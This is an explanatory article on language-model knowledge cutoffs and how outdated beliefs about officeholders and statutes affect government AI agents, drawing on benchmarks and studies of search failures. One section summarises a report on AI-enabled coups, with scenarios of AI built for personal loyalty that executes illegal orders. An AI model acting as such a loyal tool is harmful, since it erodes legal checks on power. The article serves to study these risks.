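# Knowledge cutoffs and outdated beliefs about who holds office and what the law says

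## What a knowledge cutoff is, and why it matters to an AI that serves an office

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a language model's training data contains nothing, or too little to rely on. Nearly everything a large language model, a computer program that writes text, can state about the world comes from text written before that date. It can therefore name as minister someone who has since resigned, or apply a statute that the legislature has since amended. Such an error does little harm to someone asking out of curiosity, but it matters more when the model acts on orders inside a government office, because appointments and amendments change who may give those orders and within what limits.

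A model acquires its knowledge in training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text and adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. A further stage, post-training, turns the result into a usable assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes both stages in its Transparency Hub (2026) and lists the training data, which include public internet text, private datasets and text generated by other models. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. Anthropic's *Models overview* states that a dated release is identical on every platform and does not change. Businesses want that stability because software they build on a model should behave the same way next month. But frozen weights cannot include the result of an election held after the freeze.

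Trained memory is the information a model can output from its weights alone, without a document or search. An outdated belief is one that was true at some point in the period the training data covers but is false now.

### Why one model can have two cutoffs

Anthropic publishes two dates for many of its models. The training data cutoff is the date when the training data ends. The reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and it can fall months earlier. In Anthropic's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ran through July 2025, but the model is most dependable only through January 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* shows a similar gap for a smaller model, from February to July 2025. The two dates can also be the same, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as both for a model of September 2026.

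One likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about events for years after they happen. News reports come first, followed by commentary, encyclopedia entries and court filings. A collection of text that stops in July therefore contains plenty about the previous winter but relatively little about June.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, estimated separately for each source in the training data by testing models against successive versions of the same material. Effective cutoffs often differed drastically from the dates developers reported. The paper attributes this to old text in new editions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and to deduplication procedures that handle nearly identical passages poorly. So a model with one official cutoff may in practice have many, and its knowledge of a government website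 could lag well behind its knowledge of the newspapers.

Developers differ in how much of this they disclose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single date, 30 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. An agency cannot tell from this warning which date applies to its own statutes. One company's pages can also mix the two kinds of date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is when that model's training data ends. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it gives August 2025, which *Models overview* lists as the reliable date, with training data running to January 2026.

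Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable, since results for older models show that the answer can be wrong by a year or more. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates where a model's knowledge ends, compares the developer's stated cutoff, the model's own answer and the measured date. Anthropic gave January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's answer was April 2024, and the test found two breaks in its knowledge, in February 2023 and December 2024. Claude 3 Opus placed its cutoff in 2021, while the developer's date was August 2023. For a version of DeepSeek-V3, the benchmark lists no developer's date, but the model's answer was September 2023 and the test's estimate was July 2024.

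The gap between a model's knowledge cutoff and the present also keeps growing after release, and models stay in service for a long time. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025 with reliable knowledge up to February 2025. Anthropic still listed it among its most recent models in September 2026, when that knowledge was about nineteen months old.

### How later facts reach a frozen model

Retrieval is one of two common ways to give a model facts from after its cutoff. It means fetching documents while answering, by web search or from a chosen collection, and giving them to the model to read. The model can then use a page published this morning, but its weights don't change and the next conversation starts without that page. Retrieval is also optional. A later edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an organisation's administrator can disable web search. Even with search on, assistants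 make measurable errors about officeholders.

The other way is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model's developer or the organisation deploying it places before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in its own apps supplies up-to-date information, such as the company's current products. Updates to that prompt do not apply to Anthropic's API, which other organisations use to build the model into their own software. An agency that builds an agent through the API therefore has to write its own prompt and keep it current.

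Anthropic publishes the version of its prompt for some chats in which web search is off, which uses current officeholders as the standard example of knowledge that goes out of date. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026, 9 November edition) gives the model the present date and a reliable cutoff at the end of May 2026. It tells the model to answer questions about officeholders with the latest information it has from before the cutoff, say that this may be outdated, and point the user to web search. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the same instruction with a cutoff one month later.

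The Opus 5 prompt also includes a notice about export controls. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 to comply with controls from the US Department of Commerce, and the Department lifted them on 30 June. Both events fall after the training data ends, so the model knows of them "only from this notice", as Anthropic puts it. If Anthropic had written the notice in mid-June and never revised it, the model would have kept describing the restriction after it ended. Facts in a system prompt go out of date, as facts in the weights do, and someone has to update them.

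Anthropic's instruction suits a conversation, because a person reads the warning and can check. It suits an agent less well, since an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks itself, such as changing entries in a database. An agent ordered to suspend a licence either enters the suspension or leaves the record alone, and the record has no place to note that the agent's information may be old.

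### Serving the office instead of the person

An AI system's principal is the person or body whose instructions it is meant to follow. In government, the principal could be an office, meaning the legally defined role and its powers, or the officeholder, meaning the person who fills that role at a given time. The choice usually makes no visible difference, because the AI receives its orders from the officeholder either way. It matters when the officeholder leaves or asks for something the law does not allow.

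The best-developed case against making the person the principal comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. It argues that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and other workers, and since any of them may refuse, power stays somewhat spread out. AI systems that can replace those people remove this constraint if their makers build them to be loyal to one leader, who then no longer has to persuade anyone. The report treats this as one of three dangers, alongside exclusive access to the most capable systems and AI with hidden loyalties.

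The report illustrates the danger with invented scenarios. In one, a popular president deploys AI across the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the deployment goes ahead. In another, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state but gives no clear guidance on which prevails when they conflict, so some illegal orders go through. The military scenario has the more useful lesson for designers of such systems, because it shows that this can happen without anyone intending to remove the law, if they fail to rank it above the head of state.

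Forethought recommends rules that require AI systems to follow the law and prevent government AI from serving partisan interests. A single agency can most naturally satisfy both by making the office the AI's principal and letting the law limit what the office can order.

The scenarios in this argument are illustrations with no real cases behind them yet, and they assume AI that surpasses top human experts and already fills key institutions. Forethought also expects real pressure in favour of lawful AI, above all in government and the military, where scrutiny is heavy. An AI that serves the office still obeys whoever holds it, so this design can't stop a leader who persuades the legislature to widen the office's powers. It could still be a considerable safeguard, because a leader who wants to stay on after a term ends, or to exceed the office's powers, needs staff who will overlook it, and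 an AI bound to the office should refuse to.

That protection, however, depends on two facts about the present. The rule "The Director may suspend a licence" names a role and a power, but it doesn't identify who is Director this week or show whether the legislature has changed the rule since the model was trained on it. The AI therefore needs current information about who holds the office and about the version in force of the law, which is the wording that has legal effect on the date in question. Either can change overnight without the other changing.

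### The licensing agency

In a hypothetical case, a public agency licenses building contractors. By statute, its Director may suspend a contractor's licence, and an AI agent carries out the suspension orders. The agent checks that each order comes from the Director and that the law allows it, then marks the licence as suspended in the public register and notifies the contractor. The agency's login system identifies the person who sent the order, but the agent relies on its own belief about whether that person is the Director.

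The agent's model has a knowledge cutoff at the end of June. In September a new Director replaces the old one. In October an amendment takes effect that makes a suspension valid only if the agency's board countersigns it. Nobody updates the agent's instructions. In November the agent's beliefs can be in any of four states, depending on what it has learned in the meantime.

| Belief about who is Director | Belief about the law | What the agent does |
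| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Takes orders from the new Director only, and holds each suspension until the board countersigns |
| Right | Wrong | Suspends licences on the new Director's order alone, without the board |
| Wrong | Right | Turns away the new Director's orders, even with the board's countersignature; would act for the former Director if the board countersigned |
| Wrong | Wrong | Turns away the new Director's orders, and suspends licences on the former Director's word alone |

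The worst outcome is in the last row, where the former Director, now a private citizen who may still have a working login, can put a contractor out of work with one message. The designers built the agent to serve the office, but it behaves as if its job were to serve a particular person. Forethought is concerned about leaders who obtain that kind of loyalty on purpose. Here an outdated belief produces it by accident, and on a far smaller scale.

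If the agent is wrong about who the Director is but right about the law, the board should prevent that abuse, since a functioning board would not countersign an order from someone who has left. The harm comes from the agent refusing the new Director's valid orders. For example, a contractor whose scaffolding keeps collapsing stays in business because the agent will not accept a valid suspension. But the fault comes to light quickly, when the agent rejects the new Director's first order.

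An agent with current information about who the Director is, but not about the law, may apply the old law for months before anyone notices. The new Director sees the agent carry out orders as given. The board hears nothing, because the agent's information about the law is too old to show that it should ask the board. The first person with a reason to look up the statute may be a suspended contractor's lawyer, and by then every suspension since October is open to challenge.

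The agent could avoid all three failures by holding an order until a human official confirms the Director's name and the current law. If it did this for every order, it would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. To do it only in doubtful cases, the agent would have to recognise them, and it can't tell from an outdated belief alone that the belief is old. The former Director's name and the old wording of the statute were both correct in June, when the training data ended.

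## Why a trained model names the previous officeholder

Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as US president on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Reuters asked Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, to name the president. As Paul (2025) reported in *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion on name of US president*, it replied, "The current president of the United States is Joe Biden," then added that, according to the most recent information available, Trump had taken office on 20 January. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Meta had begun an emergency procedure it uses for urgent faults. A Meta spokesperson said that all generative AI systems sometimes return outdated results.

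Training a model takes far longer than three days, so the chatbot's model can't have learned of the event from training. The added sentence probably came from a web search or from instructions Meta had written. The chatbot therefore had the new president's name available and still gave the old one.

A model gives an outdated name for one of two reasons. Sometimes the change came after the knowledge cutoff, so the new name is absent from the weights and has to come from outside the model. In other cases, the training data covered the change and the weights hold both names, but the model still gives the older one. A better question may then be enough to get the new one.

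*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these cases by comparing the model's cutoff with the term of the person it names. At the licensing agency, the Director changed after the model's June cutoff. If the agent names the Director who held the post in June, the answer was right when the training data ended, and the paper calls the error "obsolete-current". Only this kind of error follows from the cutoff alone. If the agent names someone who left before June, the answer was already out of date at the cutoff, and the error is "stale recall". The paper uses "anachronism" when a model names a past Director even though the present one took office before the cutoff.

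### When the weights hold both names

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, measured how often a model holds the newer name but favours the older one. They call this parametric temporal conflict, "parametric" meaning stored in the weights. Take the question *q*, "Who is the CEO of Deutsche Telekom?", and the handover from René Obermann to Timotheus Höttges at the start of 2014. A model is in conflict over this question if it meets two conditions. Without a date, it gives the older name the higher probability:

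$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q)$$

With a cue *c*, a date from the newer holder's term, the newer name becomes much more probable:

$$P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c)$$

The date contains no name, so the model must have drawn the newer name from its weights. The researchers counted any case in which the newer name scored higher with the date, however small the margin.

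A model that learned little about either person could also meet both conditions by chance, so the researchers added a filter. When the question included the date, the newer name had to have an average log-probability of at least −3 per token (a word or piece of a word), or about 5% probability per token. The researchers counted cases below this threshold as ignorance and excluded them from the headline rates.

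The test set contains 8,746 handovers from 2010 to 2024 among heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The researchers took them from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain. They kept a handover only if the new term began within 60 days of the old one's end and the earlier holder had served at least 180 days, long enough to be reflected in the training data. Software applied these rules, and the researchers had not finished a planned manual check of 200 records when the paper came out.

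They tested four models with openly available weights: Qwen-2.5 in two sizes, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four are small by present standards and are base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training. The main test compares the probabilities the model gives the two names, without having it write an answer.

Without a date, each model gave the older name a higher probability in 53 to 54% of the handovers. Among the handovers that passed the filter, the conflict rate was 4.1% for the smaller Qwen model, 7.1% for the larger, 8.5% for Mistral and 10.3% for Llama. Conflict therefore explains only a small part of the preference for older names. Before filtering, adding a date reversed some of those preferences, from about one in twenty for the smaller Qwen to one in seven for Llama. Much of the rest is probably due to ignorance, since the smaller Qwen passed the filter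 on only 28% of the handovers and Llama on 66%.

Some of the "new" officeholders in the test set have also since left office. One record is France's 2012 handover from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande, who left office in 2017, so neither man is the right answer to an undated question about France's head of state. The rates are best read as a measure of how older and newer names compete, and Hossain and colleagues warn that the rates don't estimate how often users would meet the problem.

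Heads of state had the highest conflict rates in almost every comparison, from 6.6% in the smaller Qwen model to 23.5% in Llama before filtering. That was two to three times the rate of the next-highest kind of position. The set includes only 183 head-of-state handovers, so the figures are imprecise, but models are evidently not more reliable on famous offices. An agency also couldn't rely on a list of risky offices, because all four models were in conflict on only six handovers.

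### What a date in the question can and cannot do

In the cases identified as conflicts, the researchers put a short date, such as "In 2014:", before the plain question. The newer name then scored higher in 61% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and in 78 to 81% for the other three. When the prompt instead told the models to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact, the newer name scored higher in only 15 to 42% of cases. A prompt for an agent should therefore state the date, not just ask for current information.

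The 61 to 81%, however, covers only cases already known to respond to dates, because a case counted as a conflict only if a longer dated question had brought out the newer name. The researchers also knew when each handover happened and chose a date inside the newer holder's term. Across the whole set the benefit was small, with Llama giving the newer name the higher probability in 46.0% of handovers without a date and 50.5% with one. Since the date corrected 7.3% of the handovers, it must also have switched nearly 3% from the newer name to the older.

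The result also doesn't hold when the models write answers freely. On conflict cases, they answered the dated question with the newer name at most 15% of the time. Base models often continue a question with something else, for example that the head of state of Sri Lanka is the President.

*Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2025) provides better evidence on written answers. The researchers showed Llama 2, whose training data ran to September 2022, examples of short answers and then asked it for the current prime minister of Japan. It named Yoshihide Suga, who had left office in 2021. When they shifted the model's internal state towards the year 2022, it named Fumio Kishida, who held the office that year. Their method improved answer scores by up to 10 points compared with asking the question without a date, and by up to 5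 compared with including one.

Hossain and colleagues also studied their models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model passes to the next. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. They took the activations at the last token of the dated question in a single layer and copied them into the run of the undated question. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer to the newer name in 72 to 85% of cases. Patching any one of roughly the first 60% of the layers had almost no effect.

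This supports the claim that the newer name is in the weights. It is weaker evidence about where the preference forms, because the most effective layer in Llama was the last one, and copying that layer's activations comes close to copying the answer. The researchers also added one fixed pattern of numbers, computed from the effect of dates, to the activations. In the larger Qwen model, this switched the answer in 62% of conflict cases, against 18% for a random pattern of the same size. In Mistral the difference was much smaller, at 29% against 24%.

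The most discouraging result for agents is that conflicts were hard to detect in advance. The researchers trained a detector to predict from a model's activations, before the model answered, whether a question would cause a conflict. On offices it hadn't seen, the detector scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the main setting it caught 3 to 23% of the conflicts. An agent built on such a model has no usable internal warning for deciding which orders to hold for a human check.

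### Why the older name may win

Hossain and colleagues suggest that a model favors the older name because it has seen that name more often. If a minister served for eight years and a successor took over four months before the cutoff, the training data contains eight years of news reports, speeches and court filings that name the first minister, but only four months of comparable text that names the successor. Pretraining trains the model to predict all of this text, so the name that has followed the words "the minister" more often could end up with the higher probability.

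The paper tests this hypothesis only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families, and doesn't count how often each name occurs in any model's training data. One result fits the hypothesis poorly. The two Qwen models were trained on the same data, so their exposure to each name should have been the same, yet they had only 38 conflicts in common, while Mistral and Llama had 193. This comparison is limited, though, because the smaller Qwen model had learned relatively few of the newer names.

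The problem was known well before these models existed. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) described an averaging effect in T5, an early Google language model. Training text usually came without its date, so statements from different years contradicted one another and the model had low confidence in any of them. The version of T5 trained without dates named Janet Yellen as chair of the Federal Reserve for 2019, when Jerome Powell held the post, and Michael Bloomberg as mayor of New York City for 2016, when Bill de Blasio was mayor.

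The undated model also named Theresa May as head of the British government for 2011, five years before she took office. Dhingra and colleagues describe the model as choosing the more common or newsworthy name, which in this case was the later one. So a model may favour whoever appears in the most text, and just after a handover that is usually the previous officeholder.

To fix this, the researchers put the year in front of every training text, for example "year: 2014". They trained on news from 2010 to 2018 and tested with fill-in-the-blank questions from Wikidata. The dated version scored 29.6 out of 100 for the years covered by training and 22.2 for 2019 and 2020, compared with 28.1 and 19.8 for the undated version. None of the versions could name people who took up their posts after the training period. The dated version did better for 2019 and 2020 because it retained facts that had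 not changed.

Dating the text also made the model's confidence fall faster for facts that had changed before than for facts that had stayed the same, as the year in the question moved into the future. An agent could use this, because a model with that property would at least be less sure of a Director's name than of a capital city.

### The year a model assumes

A model's answer about who holds an office now also depends on what year the model assumes it is. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this in two ways. They gave models fragments such as "In 2019 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be past tense ("was", "were") or present and future ("is", "are", "will"). The model's implied current year is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely. They also asked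 the models directly what year it was.

Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The method in *Dated Data* was off by 2.71 years for the same models. A model's implied year is therefore close to its cutoff. This fits the obsolete-current error, in which an agent in November still treats the June Director as current. It doesn't explain why a model would name someone who had left before the training data ended.

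The year a model gives when asked directly what year it is comes from post-training. Before post-training, a small model called OLMo2-1B gave scattered years that averaged 2011. After the first stage, it answered 2023 to every version of the question. When the researchers shifted all the years in the post-training data, the stated year moved with them. The implied year comes from pretraining, and the researchers found that it followed how years and verb tenses occur together in the pretraining text.

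Because the two years have different origins, correcting one does not necessarily correct the other. The researchers tested 351 years, from 1900 to 2250, using a system prompt that gave each as the current year. In a version of OLMo2-1B trained to use such prompts, the stated year was correct 94.6% of the time, but the implied year was correct only 1.7% of the time. Among the larger models, Qwen3.5-27B had the most accurate implied year, at 53.3%, although its stated year was always correct. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and direct changes to the weights also failed to move both years together.

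These figures overstate the difficulty for an ordinary agency, whose model needs to move forward by months, not decades or centuries. When the prompt gave 2029, for instance, the small model's implied year became 2029. The experiment also measured verb tense, not officeholders. The researchers also tried to infer the assumed year from factual questions but got no clear result. An agent could therefore date a letter correctly while other parts of its output still reflect an earlier year, but whether this leads it to name the wrong Director is untested.

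### Retraining the model

The most thorough way to correct outdated beliefs within the model is to train it further on newer text. Training on new text alone makes a model lose older facts, so developers mix old and new text. Dhingra and colleagues found that this takes much less computation if the model is trained on text marked with its date. With an even mixture of old and new news, their model needed 10,000 further steps to match one retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps, and it kept its older knowledge.

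An agent in an office also needs the older facts. If the previous Director signed a suspension in August, a change of Director in September doesn't cancel it, and an agent that no longer knows the earlier Director's name could mistake the order for a forgery. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tested whether a model can retain both older and newer facts and give the one that fits the period in question. It combined further training on text with preference tuning, which shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. The method scored 0.982 out of 1 overall. On questions that named an earlier period, it raised the score from 0.782 to 0.954.

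The details of the tuning mattered a great deal. The answers in most pairs differed mainly in style, and standard preference tuning made the model less likely to give facts it had just learned. The overall score fell to 0.738, below that of the model with no preference tuning. The good result also came from a model that had practised on questions about the old facts, so a model updated without such careful teaching may not do as well.

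Even a perfect method would leave the model out of date between one update and the next.

### Changing one fact at a time

Knowledge editing aims to update a model more quickly by changing a single stored fact directly. Methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit locate the weights that seem to hold the fact and alter them. This requires access to the weights, so an agency that uses a closed model through its developer's service can't do it.

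Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested knowledge editing on realistic changes, such as new government officials and chief executives. They gave the posts to invented people so that the model, Qwen3-32B, could not already know the answers. After being edited with ROME, the model gave the new fact 90.3% of the time when asked directly, but answered only 3.0% of the questions that used the new fact as a step to another answer. For example, a model may be able to name a new prime minister but not the prime minister's wife.

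The table gives Gao and colleagues' results, as percentages correct, for answers without written reasoning. The last column covers related facts that should have stayed the same. The unedited model scored 97.0% on these.

| Method | New fact, question reworded | Questions that depend on the new fact | Questions that need two or three new facts | Related facts that should not change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
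| ROME | 37.7 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 76.3 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 3.6 | 15.6 | 80.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 15.6 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 86.5 | 36.5 | 88.4 |
| Training on multi-step questions | 99.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 | 90.4 |

When the model wrote out its reasoning step by step before answering, its recall of facts edited directly with ROME fell from 90.3% to 5.3%, even when the question asked for the fact directly. Agents commonly reason this way before they act.

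When the licensing agent checks an order, it has to use the new fact to decide whether the sender is the Director, without being asked to name the Director. After an edit with ROME, the agent might pass a test in which staff ask for the Director's name but still accept orders from the former Director.

Gao and colleagues designed the best method in the table, which adds a short background story to the new fact. The model writes questions that need the fact as an intermediate step. One copy of the model answers them with the story in its prompt, and the researchers train another copy to give the same answers, mostly without the story. Using step-by-step reasoning, the trained copy correctly answered 99.0% of the questions that needed several new facts. The researchers also saw it apply new facts where they didn't belong, an error that could be harmful in a public register.

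Fine-tuning scores fairly well in the table but much lower in other work, and the order of the steps in the test questions may be part of the reason. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) separated two-step questions that end in the new fact from those that begin with it. Plain fine-tuning was right 81 to 89% of the time when the new fact was the final answer, but only about 30% of the time when the model had to start from the new fact and continue to an older one. In a common benchmark, 241 of the 300 two-step test cases for one model ended in the new fact, so an average over all 300 obscures the low accuracy on the rest.

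To answer where the new prime minister was born, a model must first identify the prime minister and then recall the birthplace. The paper also measured the model's activations at the first step and found that fine-tuning had not moved them any closer to the new person. The paper's own method, LEGIBLE, corrected this. On the harder questions, a model edited with LEGIBLE was more accurate than the unedited model had been with its original facts.

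The simplest alternative is to state the new fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this with fine-tuning, using questions that depend on a chain of about four facts, such as where the British prime minister's spouse was born. They counted an answer as a success only if it was right and the reasoning agreed with every fact in the chain. Fine-tuning on the missing facts barely helped, raising Qwen-3 8B's success rate from 10.3% to 10.4%. With the same facts in the prompt, the model reached 77.7%, and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 22.9% to 70.8%. Llama-3.2 11B hardly improved, from 12.5% to 13.1%.

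Adding more facts to the prompt could also hurt performance. When Feng and colleagues supplied the missing facts for all 500 questions at once, the success rate of Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. An agency using a small model therefore has reason to give it only the few appointments relevant to the order it is processing, rather than the full staff list.

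Feng and colleagues also found models reaching the right answer through the wrong person. A model asked where the current president's spouse was born might use a former president and still be right because both presidents' spouses were born in the same place. An agency that tests only its agent's final decisions could miss the same error. If the old and new Directors would both have approved a suspension, the register will look correct whichever Director the agent relied on.

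## Why assistants with web search still miss a change of office

An assistant with web search could name the current officeholder even if what it learned in training is out of date. To do so, it has to decide to search, choose a query that would reveal the change, find a page written after the change, and read that page correctly.

Assistants were failing at several of these steps in 2025. In late May and early June, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of 2,709 answers had at least one significant problem and 20% had a significant accuracy problem. Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy errors.

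When journalists asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT also described Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after both had left office. Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one.

The three wrong answers about the Pope had different faults. Copilot cited a Wikipedia article on Francis and gave the date of his death, but still called him the current Pope. ChatGPT cited an irrelevant Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster. Gemini cited no article and suggested that the user look for one. Other answers relied on old sources. Copilot, for example, reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

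On the BBC's own questions, the share of assistants' answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the 2025 round, although the share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026, but that figure describes products that were a year old by then.

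### Deciding whether to search

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela or captured Maduro. Perplexity answered that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary were probably misinformation. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024.

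Wired described these answers as "expected behavior" for models limited by their cutoffs. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Tow Center staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was presumably the same both times. The Tow Center concluded that the system was inconsistent about when to search. It called this a "product defect" because the companies advertise web search as the feature that keeps answers current.

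Searching takes time and computing power, so assistants don't do it for every question. An automated system decides when to search based on the question and its context, but the companies don't disclose how it decides. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the magazine's question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center took this to mean that the system had used less computing power on the question and may have answered from old data.

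An agency needs a newer model if the cutoff caused the error, but a system that always searches if the cause was a decision not to search. The correct answer on 5 January favours the second reading, since the assistant gave it despite an old cutoff. However, the evidence is only one question asked twice, and two more days of news coverage may have made a search both more likely and more useful.

Wired's question also named the event, which gave the assistants a reason to search. Most requests that depend on a change of office don't mention the change.

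### Choosing what to search for

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, tested whether assistants discover a change that the request doesn't mention. Suppose an event changes a fact from $f_{\text{old}}$ to $f_{\text{new}}$. Anne Hidalgo, for example, left office as mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. Let $K_{\text{old}}$ and $K_{\text{new}}$ be what is known about the world before and after this update *u*, and let $A(q; K)$ be the set of valid answers to a question *q* given that knowledge. The questions that the update affects, which the paper calls probes, are those whose valid answers differ:

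$$Q(u) = \{q : A(q; K_{\text{old}}) \neq A(q; K_{\text{new}})\}$$

A direct probe asks outright which of the two facts holds, such as "Is Anne Hidalgo currently serving as mayor of Paris?" All other affected questions are indirect probes:

$$Q_{\text{ind}}(u) = Q(u) \setminus Q_{\text{dir}}(u)$$

The benchmark's indirect probes are requests for recommendations. In Hidalgo's case, the user is organising a summit on the "15-minute city", an approach to urban planning, and wants leaders of major European capitals to sign a pledge for their cities. Hidalgo would have been an obvious suggestion while she was mayor, but she can no longer sign for Paris. The assistant fails if it recommends her as though she were still mayor.

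An assistant could also pass by chance if it left Hidalgo out for reasons unrelated to her leaving office. To reduce this risk, the researchers gave each model each request three times with search turned off, and kept the request for that model only if it recommended the former officeholder every time. The events all came after the models' reported cutoffs, so these answers approximate what each model would have recommended before the change. If the name disappears when search is on, the model has probably found the change.

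This filter makes the test hard by design, because a model always scores zero on the remaining requests without search, so the results don't estimate how often assistants make this error in general. Of 3,755 candidate requests about ended terms, Claude Opus 4.7 named the former officeholder all three times in only 299, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 1,712.

The events were 751 ended terms of office and 2,078 deaths of public figures between February and June 2026. Phukan and colleagues tested eight models released that spring or shortly before, using up to 200 events of each type per model. They ran six of the models with the provider's own search tool, which is closest to what users see, and all eight with one shared search tool that recorded every query. They also compared low and high reasoning effort, which is how much a model reasons before it answers. The table shows the percentage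 of questions about ended terms that the models answered correctly with the providers' own tools.

| Model | Direct, low effort | Indirect, low effort | Direct, high effort | Indirect, high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.7 | 84.6 | 96.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 76.5 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 60.0 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 70.5 | 34.0 | 99.0 | 83.0 |
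| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.1 | 68.7 | 89.6 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.5 | 64.5 | 91.0 | 74.5 |

For ended terms, the median drop from direct to indirect probes was 18.7 percentage points at low effort and 15.0 at high effort. For deaths, the drop was larger, at 40.5 and 27.5 points. Several of the providers have since released newer models, which may do better.

Phukan and colleagues suggest that models do better on ended terms than on deaths because officeholders change routinely, so a model is more likely to check whether someone still holds a post than whether that person is alive. The queries recorded with the shared tool support this. In every configuration (a combination of model, search tool and effort), models skipped searching less often on ended terms than on deaths. Higher effort also helped mainly by making models check. On ended terms, it reduced failures with no relevant search by 9.1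 points on average and raised accuracy by 9.4.

The models' instructions included the current date, their knowledge cutoff, and a direction to search before answering anything that might have changed since that cutoff. Even so, in the median configuration, half of the failures on officeholders whose terms had ended involved no query about whether the person still held the post or who held it now. For deaths, in 13 of the 15 configurations with the shared tool, at least three quarters of the failures involved no query that could have revealed the death, even indirectly.

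Some models ran many searches but never checked whether the person they named still held office. One request was for Catholic leaders in the western United States with ties to a particular student organisation. Kimi K2.6 ran seven searches, including one about the organisation's January 2026 conference in Denver, and found a report that Archbishop Samuel Aquila had opened the conference. Aquila had left the post on 7 February, but the model recommended him as the current archbishop. A search for an officeholder's recent activities tends to return reports from before the departure, which can look like confirmation that the person is still in office.

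In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up Winfried Kretschmann's views on subsidies for combustion engines, adding "2024 OR 2025" to the query. All the results that had dates were from 2020, and the model recommended Kretschmann as head of government in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, an office he had left in May 2026. The model may have added those years because it was using an outdated current year, which van Adrichem and colleagues found models can carry over from training, but the benchmark didn't test for this. Both models answered correctly when the researchers asked directly whether the man still held his post.

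### Finding a current page

A well-chosen query can still return an outdated page. In one BlindToChange case, Claude Opus 4.7 searched for current Indian chief ministers who had once been the national railway minister. The search returned "Meet the Chief Minister", an undated page on the West Bengal government's website that presented Mamata Banerjee as the sitting chief minister. Banerjee had left office on 9 May 2026, but the model recommended her. An agency therefore can't assume that restricting its agent to official sources will prevent this error.

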